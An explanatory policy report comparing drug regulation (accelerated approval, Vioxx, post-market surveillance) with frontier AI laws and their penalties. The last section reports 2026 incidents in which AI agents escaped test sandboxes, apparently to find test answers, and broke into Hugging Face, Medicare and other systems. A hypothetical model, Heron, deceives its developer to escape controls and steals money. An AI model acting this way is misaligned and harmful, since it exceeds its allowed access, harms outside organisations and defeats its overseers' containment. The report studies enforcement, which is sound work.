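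The duty to confirm a drug's benefit after approval is weakest for doubtful drugs, which most need the check. A company with such a drug has a reason to go slowly, because the drug earns money until the trial ends. Among drugs that eventually gained full approval, the most beneficial tended to finish their trials soonest, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*. Stalling may not be the whole explanation, since a large benefit also shows up sooner. Delay is a warning sign either way, and it is common. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that many of the studies companies must run after approval are behind schedule or overdue.

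Congress tightened the programme in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, companies must report progress every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing an approval. The first change is probably the most useful, because a company has more reason to start a trial when it can't sell the drug without one. Patients are also more willing to join a trial that might give them a placebo when they can't yet get the drug from their own doctor.

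Two lung cancer drugs show how the FDA's accelerated approval programme screens drugs before sale and withdraws approval afterwards. In September 2026, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo gave up seeking accelerated approval for an experimental drug after the FDA indicated that their data would not support it, as Fidler (2026) reports in *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*. On 30 September, the FDA withdrew its accelerated approval of Zepzelca for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy. A confirmatory trial had failed to show that the drug helped them live longer, according to Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*. Zepzelca had been on sale for this use for more than six years, since its approval in June 2020, and it remains on the market for another use.

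Early approval also leaves more safety problems to find later. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020 received a new warning or other safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Safety actions followed for 12 of the 13 drugs whose confirmatory studies had to include safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. This may be because companies find more harm when they have to look for it, or because the FDA required safety analyses for drugs it was already worried about.

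### Side effects after approval

Safety problems can also emerge after full approval. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They found that 32% of the drugs had at least one later safety event (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). The 123 events comprised 61 boxed warnings, the most serious warning a drug's label can carry, 59 safety announcements and 3 withdrawals. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval (Medical Xpress, 2017, *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval*).

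These figures count FDA actions, not how many people the drugs harmed. A high number could mean that drugs are dangerous or that the FDA is good at finding problems, and Downing told Brennan that the study could not show whether the agency was finding the right number of problems. The study does show that approval after large trials leaves a lot unknown, and that the FDA usually responds by changing the label.

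The oldest way to learn about side effects is to wait for doctors, patients and companies to report them. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* cites a review by Hazell and Shakir of 37 studies that compared reports with the number of side effects known or expected to have occurred. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and 95% for serious side effects.

Even conspicuous drug reactions go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a rare, often fatal disease, usually caused by medicines, in which the skin comes off in sheets. Canada had 674 cases over six years, and its reporting system received reports of about 4% of them, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. A regulator can still notice a disease like this, since a handful of reports naming the same drug would stand out. Reports are much less useful when the side effect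 is an illness that many patients would have had anyway.

### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, mostly in people of an age when heart attacks are common anyway. The FDA approved it in May 1999 for arthritis and pain. Merck compared it with naproxen, an older painkiller, in VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 patients. Vioxx roughly halved serious damage to the stomach and gut, but about 0.5% of the patients taking it had heart attacks or similar events, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen.

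Merck gave the results to the FDA in June 2000. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was harming hearts or naproxen was protecting them. The researchers suggested that naproxen was protecting them. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that scientists outside the company urged the FDA to ask for another safety trial. The FDA did not ask for one, and Congress did not give it the power to order such studies until 2007. The Vioxx label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes in April 2002.

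The answer came from a placebo-controlled trial of whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. After 18 months of treatment, patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks and strokes than those on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, more than four years after submitting the VIGOR results. By then about 20 million Americans had taken it, according to Merck's *2004 Annual Report*. The following February, FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 that the drug's benefits still justified selling it, but Vioxx never returned to the American market.

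Estimates of the harm from Vioxx differ widely. David Graham, an FDA scientist, calculated that the drug had caused up to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States and that up to 40% of them, or as many as 56,000, may have been fatal, according to HealthDay (2005). *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives about 100,000 heart attacks and 10,000 deaths. The case counts are roughly similar, and most of the gap in deaths comes from the share of cases assumed to be fatal.

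### What Merck paid

In November 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 26,600 lawsuits over Vioxx, representing 47,000 plaintiffs. AP's *Vioxx settlement costs Merck $4.85-billion* (2007) reports that analysts had once predicted a bill of up to $50 billion, but Merck had won 10 of the 15 verdicts by then. It is hard to prove that a drug caused one person's heart attack, even when it clearly caused thousands.

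In 2011 Merck agreed to pay the government another $950 million, including a $321.6 million criminal fine. The criminal charge was misbranding, which the FDA had also used against the elixir. Merck had promoted Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis for almost three years before the FDA approved that use, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*. Only the civil part of the settlement covered misleading statements about the drug's effect on the heart. A judge imposed the fine in 2012, after a seven-year investigation, and hoped it would send the industry a signal about promoting drugs for unapproved uses.

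Vioxx sales had been $2.5 billion a year, according to Reuters (2004). The criminal fine equaled about 47 days of those sales, and all the payments together equaled about two years and four months. The payments also came late, and a seven-year delay roughly halves the value of a penalty at the 10% discount rate used earlier for Aldgate. A company deciding in June 2000 whether to warn doctors would have valued a $4.85 billion settlement in 2007 at about $2.4 billion, or less than one more year of sales. Sales aren't profit, though, and nobody at Merck could have known in 2000 what the settlement would be.

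The payments were also small next to the harm. In 2008 the US Department of Transportation began valuing the prevention of one death at $5.8 million. At that value, the lower estimate of 10,000 deaths amounts to $58 billion, ten times what Merck paid. Accounting for the drug's benefits to the stomach would reduce this figure, though many patients could have got those benefits from other drugs.

### Finding a harm that nobody reports

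Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, examined the World Health Organization's collection of side-effect reports from more than 100 countries. The first report attributing a heart attack to Vioxx arrived in late 2003, more than four years after the drug went on sale. There were enough reports to raise suspicion only in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. Of the 2,422 such reports eventually collected, 93% described heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal, which doctors and patients reported after news coverage had alerted them to the risk.

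The harm was visible much earlier in ordinary medical records. Patadia and colleagues used seven European health databases covering about 30 million people to compare how often patients had heart attacks while taking Vioxx and while not taking it. By the third quarter of 2000, the rate on Vioxx was 4.5 times as high. The ratio later settled at about two. The method does not correct for other differences between the groups, such as how ill they already were.

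Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data*, used British family doctors' records to account for those differences in two ways. They first matched 3,218 Vioxx users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not. People currently on the drug had an 18% higher risk than people who had stopped. They then checked whether Vioxx use was more common just before the event than some months earlier in the same patients. This method removes fixed differences such as sex and family history, and it gave an 83% higher risk.

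| Source of evidence | When it showed, or could have shown, the harm |
|---|---|
| VIGOR trial | June 2000, but researchers credited naproxen |
| European health records (Patadia and colleagues) | Third quarter of 2000 |
| British records, patients compared with themselves (Moslemzadeh and colleagues) | May 2001 |
| British records, patients compared with similar patients (Moslemzadeh and colleagues) | May 2002 |
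| Bowel trial with a placebo group | September 2004 |
| Side-effect reports (Patadia and colleagues) | Last quarter of 2004 |

The dates for medical records are somewhat optimistic. Patadia and colleagues think getting access to the data would have added six months to a year, and both teams already knew which drug and which illness to check. A regulator checking 1,000 drugs against 100 illnesses would examine 100,000 pairs, and at the usual level of statistical significance about 2,500 harmless pairs would look harmful by chance. The gap between 18% and 83% from the same records shows how much the method matters. Searching records this way is better at raising an alarm than at measuring a risk, so an alarm still needs a careful follow-up study.

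Graham's team did that kind of study with the records of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health insurer and hospital group. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005) found 8,143 cases of serious heart disease among people who had taken painkillers of this type. The odds were 59% higher on Vioxx than on its closest competitor, celecoxib, and about 3.6 times as high at large doses. Naproxen gave no protection, which ruled out the explanation that had reassured people in 2000. The study used patient records only up to the end of 2001 but was not published until 2005.

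In 2008 the FDA set up Sentinel, a permanent system for such comparisons, and by 2016 it held insurance data on 178 million people. This is active surveillance, meaning the agency searches for harm without waiting for a complaint. Incident-triggered enforcement worked within weeks against the elixir, which killed people quickly and in an unusual way, but it would have had little to act on with Vioxx until late 2003. Whether or not drug-style approval suits AI, a regulator facing a hidden harm like Vioxx's needs records of both people who used the product and people who did not.

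Someone also has to publish the comparison between treated and untreated patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to patients with irregular heartbeats, and a heart patient's death would have surprised few people. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* estimates that these drugs killed about 50,000 Americans a year. An early trial of one of them had found nine deaths among patients on the drug and one among those on a placebo, but the researchers did not publish it.

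## The penalties in today's frontier AI laws

The FDA can refuse to approve a drug and can withdraw a mistaken approval. The three American states that have passed frontier AI laws gave their officials neither power over AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect in stages starting the same day. The European Union's AI Act is closer to drug law, because the European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model and fine it for refusing.

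| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (most capable general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but safety framework and audit from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model | Same as California, plus registration | Same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, keep it secure |
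| Incidents to report | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, a catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | Same as California | Same as California | Death, or serious harm to health, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or basic rights |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | "Without undue delay" (2 to 15 days under a voluntary code) |
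| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can seek the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Can officials stop a model? | No | No | No | Yes, after release |

### Fines for breaking a promise

None of the state laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. SB 53 instead requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to write a safety framework and follow it. The text in AGORA lists ten topics for the framework, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using a model internally. The company decides what to promise on each topic. California can fine the company for breaking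 a promise, for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, and for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

This gives developers a reason to promise little. If Aldgate's framework commits it to a particular containment system, the state can fine it for not building the system, but a breach is much harder to prove if the framework commits it only to "appropriate" containment. Aldgate can also weaken the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves slightly less room for vagueness, because it requires the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail".

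The case for this approach is that nobody yet knows enough to write better rules. According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards because they hold much of the technical expertise, and it is meant to produce evidence for later laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of the three states, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both are good reasons to collect information, but neither justifies such a small fine for withholding it.

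All three states also fine only large developers. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must report critical incidents, but it would owe no civil penalty under these laws for hiding one. The laws do not cover models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change these definitions.

New York and Illinois bar large developers from building or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The requirement that developers pay the cost of administering the law may be more useful, because it means the regulator doesn't depend entirely on the state budget. A new office in New York's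 Department of Financial Services can also add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature.

Illinois went furthest, becoming the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) explains that the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, while the public and the state get a redacted report. An audit makes it more likely that someone will notice a broken promise, and therefore more likely that the company will be penalized for it. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, and a company can comply fully while its model is dangerous. Latham & Watkins also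 expect few firms to have both the technical knowledge and the independence that the law demands.

### What a developer has to report

The state laws define a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Suppose Heron, acting on its own, steals $900 million from bank accounts and hurts nobody. Aldgate would not have to report the theft in any of the three states, unless Heron had also deceived Aldgate to escape its controls in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm.

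The deadlines also start at different moments. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start as soon as the company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. Fifteen days is a long time to report a computer worm, and it is long compared with the one day Cruise had to report a self-driving car crash in 2023.

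Victims may never see these reports, because all three states exempt them from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Secrecy keeps useful information from attackers, but it also makes it harder for the owner of an infected computer to find out whom to sue.

California and Illinois protect employees working on catastrophic risk who report that the public faces a "specific and substantial danger", even if no harm has happened yet. In California, these employees can sue an employer that retaliates and recover their lawyers' fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that New York's law has no such protection.

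### Europe's rules

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose AI to models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, so the Act can cover models that SB 53 misses. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice that developers can sign sets the reporting deadlines, which range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to property, which would probably include Heron's theft of $900 million.

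A developer needs no approval before release, so entry is still lenient. But Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, and Article 93 lets it ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 makes a developer liable to a fine if it intentionally or negligently refuses either, or gives the Commission misleading information, even if no injury has occurred. In Henry and colleagues' terms, the Commission has a very low approval standard *S* and can enforce a withdrawal standard *z*.

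The EU AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose AI at €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to any developer with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to 15% of it, whereas the American states would fine a company of that size nothing.

### Who pays for the harm

All these fines go to governments, and a developer owes them only for breaking a duty in the law. If Aldgate followed its framework and reported on time, but a worm from its laboratory still destroyed $50 billion of other people's property, the three states could not fine it under these laws, and the victims would have to sue under ordinary law. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* and the New York law both state that they create no private right to sue over a violation, but all three laws leave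 other legal claims untouched. A victim might still use a broken framework promise as evidence that the developer was careless.

California has made such lawsuits slightly easier. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. Without this rule, Aldgate and the customer who told Heron to make money could each have argued that Heron's actions broke the link between their own conduct and the victim's loss, as a stranger's unexpected crime can. Each can still argue that the other was responsible.

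The section keeps every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. Aldgate could still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected Heron to rob a bank. That is close to the forbidden argument that Heron acted on its own, so courts will have to distinguish the two. The account holders must also still prove that Aldgate was negligent or that Heron was defective. The rule makes victims more likely to win, but they still bear the loss when nobody was careless.

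Europe's new strict liability rules for products allow only individuals to claim, and not for property used solely for work. The rules also don't make a maker liable for a product it never put on the market. Businesses whose computers were wrecked by a worm that escaped from a test would therefore need some other ground for suing.

### How the fines compare with the harm

Aldgate's containment system costs $300 million a year and cuts the yearly risk of a $50 billion accident from 2% to 1%. Suppose Aldgate has a turnover of $10 billion, every accident exposes one finable breach, and the sanction probability is 40%. The table shows how much of each penalty Aldgate would avoid, on average, by buying the system.

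| Penalty after an accident | Amount | Aldgate's expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | $4,000 |
| New York's or Illinois's maximum for a later violation | $3 million | $12,000 |
| EU maximum | $300 million | $1.2 million |
| Penalty equal to the harm | $50 billion | $200 million |
| Penalty under the *h*/*p* rule | $125 billion | $500 million |

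Under the rule, the penalty would be 125,000 times California's maximum and more than 400 times Europe's. Larger companies face larger European fines, but even these would be far below the rule's penalty. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum European fine would be about $12 billion if the Commission counted the whole group's revenue. That is about a tenth of the penalty under the rule.

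This comparison understates the deterrent effect of the fines in one respect, because the authorities can impose them before any accident happens. Suppose Aldgate promised the containment system, never built it and was certain to be caught every year. A yearly European fine of $300 million would equal the cost of the system, so Aldgate would gain nothing by skipping it. If the chance of being caught were 40%, the expected fine would fall to $120 million and Aldgate would skip the system. European fines could therefore influence large decisions, but only if the Commission inspects often enough to find breaches before they cause harm.

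California's fine could not deter Aldgate even with perfect detection. Aldgate would save $300 million and pay $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove 300 separate violations to cancel the gain. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might find several in one episode, but probably not hundreds. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, according to press reports, or $1 million roughly every 40 minutes. Cruise paid more than $1 million to one federal agency for leaving what happened to an injured pedestrian out of its reports.

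Lawmakers chose these amounts after considering larger ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and 30% for later violations, when a breach caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Even these larger penalties would have been far too small to satisfy the *h*/*p* rule.

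New York gave up more when it dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban was in the first version of the RAISE Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). It would have made an unsafe release illegal whatever the company had promised in its framework.

Heavy fines for breaking a framework might lead developers to hide their mistakes, since an incident report might reveal the breach. Heavy fines for failing to report don't raise this concern, because they give the company more reason to come forward. The states could have set a high fine for concealment and a low one for everything else, but they gave both the same limit.

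The American state laws therefore make entry lenient but provide very little severe punishment. Europe's fines are much larger, and its regulators can also order a model withdrawn from the market, but those fines too are small compared with the harm a catastrophe would cause. Unlike Cruise, AI companies in the United States have no permit to lose, so any severe punishment there would have to come mostly from lawsuits, though the companies could also lose reputation and customers.

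### Proposals in Congress

No federal statute sets comparable duties for frontier developers. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up a government review of new frontier models, but Latham & Watkins describes it as voluntary.

The White House has put more effort into limiting state laws. A December 2025 executive order aimed to limit them through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. In March 2026 the administration published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would override state AI regulation, according to Hayden's *New IFS Report on State AI Laws*. Only Congress can enact such a standard, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By June 2026, federal AI legislation had stalled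 and more states were passing their own laws, according to Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Congress has not enacted any of the frontier AI bills before it. One, from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would set daily penalties. These suit a continuing breach because the total grows until the company fixes the problem. To cancel the $300 million a year that Aldgate saves by not building its containment system, the penalty would have to be about $820,000 a day, even if Aldgate were certain to be caught. DLA Piper describes another federal proposal, under which the government would license and oversee the private organisations that audit large developers.

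In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). California's DMV needed much less to stop Cruise's driverless cars, since it could act before any hearing and had to find only an unreasonable risk. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

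The wording of any federal override matters more than the state fines. If Congress replaced only the state reporting laws, developers would escape penalties of a few million dollars, and the federal law might well set higher penalties. If the override also blocked lawsuits under state law, developers would escape the only American penalty that can grow with the harm. A Florida jury held Tesla liable for $242.6 million over a crash that killed one person and injured another, more than 240 times the most that California can fine a developer for concealing a catastrophe.

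## The 2026 agent breaches as a first test of enforcement

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during the companies' own tests. Nobody at either company had told the agents to attack those organisations. By early December 2026, no court or regulator had imposed a penalty for any of the breaches.

### The three cases

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never planned to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking computers and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them, but the models got out. OpenAI (2026) believes they were looking for the answers to the test, guessed that Hugging Face might have them, and broke in to get them.

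OpenAI's later technical report dates the escape to 8 July and the break-in to 11–13 July. The agents took login details, four private collections of code and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July, it announced the attack and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI reports that it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after its agents reached the internet, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

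OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service, so they shut it down and fixed the flaws they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents escaped through a different flaw the next day. The earlier episodes were near misses that exposed a weakness in the containment before anyone outside had suffered a serious attack.

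OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests. On 30 July, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The earliest breach was in April, and two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

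In the third case, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI may have taken some of those three months to discover the breach.

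### From breach to official action

American state officials were the first to demand answers about the Hugging Face breach. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking it to keep its records of the incident, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The letter came three weeks after the breach ended, about as long as California took to suspend Cruise's permits after its crash.

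On 29 September, a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law. It seeks a court order against further unauthorised access, but no damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

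Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent, and the two companies have worked together since the breach. LASST therefore has to show that the breach harmed LASST itself. It argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the breach.

LASST must also prove what OpenAI knew, even though Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access either knowingly or "in willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. That will be hard to show for an escape that OpenAI did not intend and took 11 days to notice, although the ignored warnings help LASST's case. One part of the order LASST wants would forbid only "knowingly" accessing other people's computers, so another accidental escape might not breach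 that part.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling its conduct a public nuisance and accusing it of misleading the public about its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state is also seeking civil penalties. The profits may be hard to calculate, since the model that did most of the hacking was never on sale. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

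The state had already tried to investigate with subpoenas, which it says OpenAI answered with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI did tell the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap suggests that voluntary disclosure had left out many incidents.

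The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to makers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

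| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI and Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 8–13 July | April onwards | June |
| Discovery | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 19 July | Late July, in Anthropic's review | By September |
| Disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | Government learned in September |
| Official response | Letter from 15 states on 3 August, EU request by October | EU request by October | Criticism from the prime minister, stricter AI rules under discussion by November |
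| Lawsuits | LASST on 29 September, California on 16 November | None known | None known, but LASST cites breaches of Australian government websites |
| Formal EU proceedings | In preparation | In preparation | None known |
| Penalty by early December | None | None | None |

### Whether the AI laws reach a test

All the breaches the Commission asked about happened during testing. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Several lawyers think this exclusion puts the breaches out of the Commission's reach.

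Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could instead treat the breaches as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's wording gives this some support, because the Article 55 duty to assess and reduce risks covers those that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If everything before release were exempt, the word "development" would add little. OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that it refers to further work on a model that is already on sale.

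The answer may differ between models. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, so the exemption is a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the unreleased research model, which did most of the hacking. Timing could also matter, because the Commission's power to fine developers began on 2 August, after the breaches, though the duties had applied for a year. If the Commission wins on all these points, it could fine OpenAI at most about $390 million, based on the company's 2025 revenue.

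California's SB 53 did not even require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. The attack caused no injury, death or catastrophe, so it could be reportable only as dangerous deception of the developer, and the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A prosecutor might contest that reading, because the exclusion covers tests designed to bring out the deception and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. The prosecutor would still have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

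OpenAI may be at greater legal risk for missing paperwork. In September, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that the company had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. In its safety framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier for four dangers: hacking, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). It then released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

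OpenAI says it is confident it complied. It assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older internal framework, and gave Astra that framework's highest rating for hacking ability. But the older framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that the July breach exposed. If the state proved three violations and won the maximum fine for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million.

California's November lawsuit relies on the state's general laws against public nuisance and unfair competition. Those laws are broad enough to cover a dangerous test, and the state can use them before anyone dies or damage reaches a billion dollars. They are less predictable, because a judge has to decide how much containment a laboratory owes the public, and OpenAI could not have looked up that standard in advance.

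### What did change the companies' conduct

OpenAI began changing its tests before any official wrote to it. On 21 July it promised stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity", and by 28 July it had deactivated the research model. It had also just disclosed pausing another unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026).

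These measures did not prevent another escape. In September, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the rules that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models constantly test the containment. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release.

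Eleven days without frontier training almost certainly cost OpenAI more than SB 53's maximum fine. But OpenAI decided how long to pause and on what conditions to resume, whereas Cruise had to satisfy the DMV before its driverless cars could return. OpenAI could keep selling its products during the pauses, and it released GPT-6 Astra between them, in early September. Two months of operation is too short to show whether the new containment rules will hold against more capable models.

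Public pressure probably led OpenAI to release more information. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026), Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called for far more detail so that others could learn from the breach. OpenAI then published updates on 28 and 29 July and, later, the full technical report. OpenAI's first disclosure had the most useful effect, because it led Anthropic to look for breaches that Anthropic and two of its victims had missed for months.

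The same openness exposed both companies to punishment. They are the only frontier developers that have publicly disclosed containment failures, according to KQED, and the Commission is reportedly preparing proceedings against both. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers may have had no such failures, or may not have looked for them. Authorities have reason to inspect every frontier developer, because punishing the two that came forward without ever inspecting the others would teach developers that it is safer not to look.

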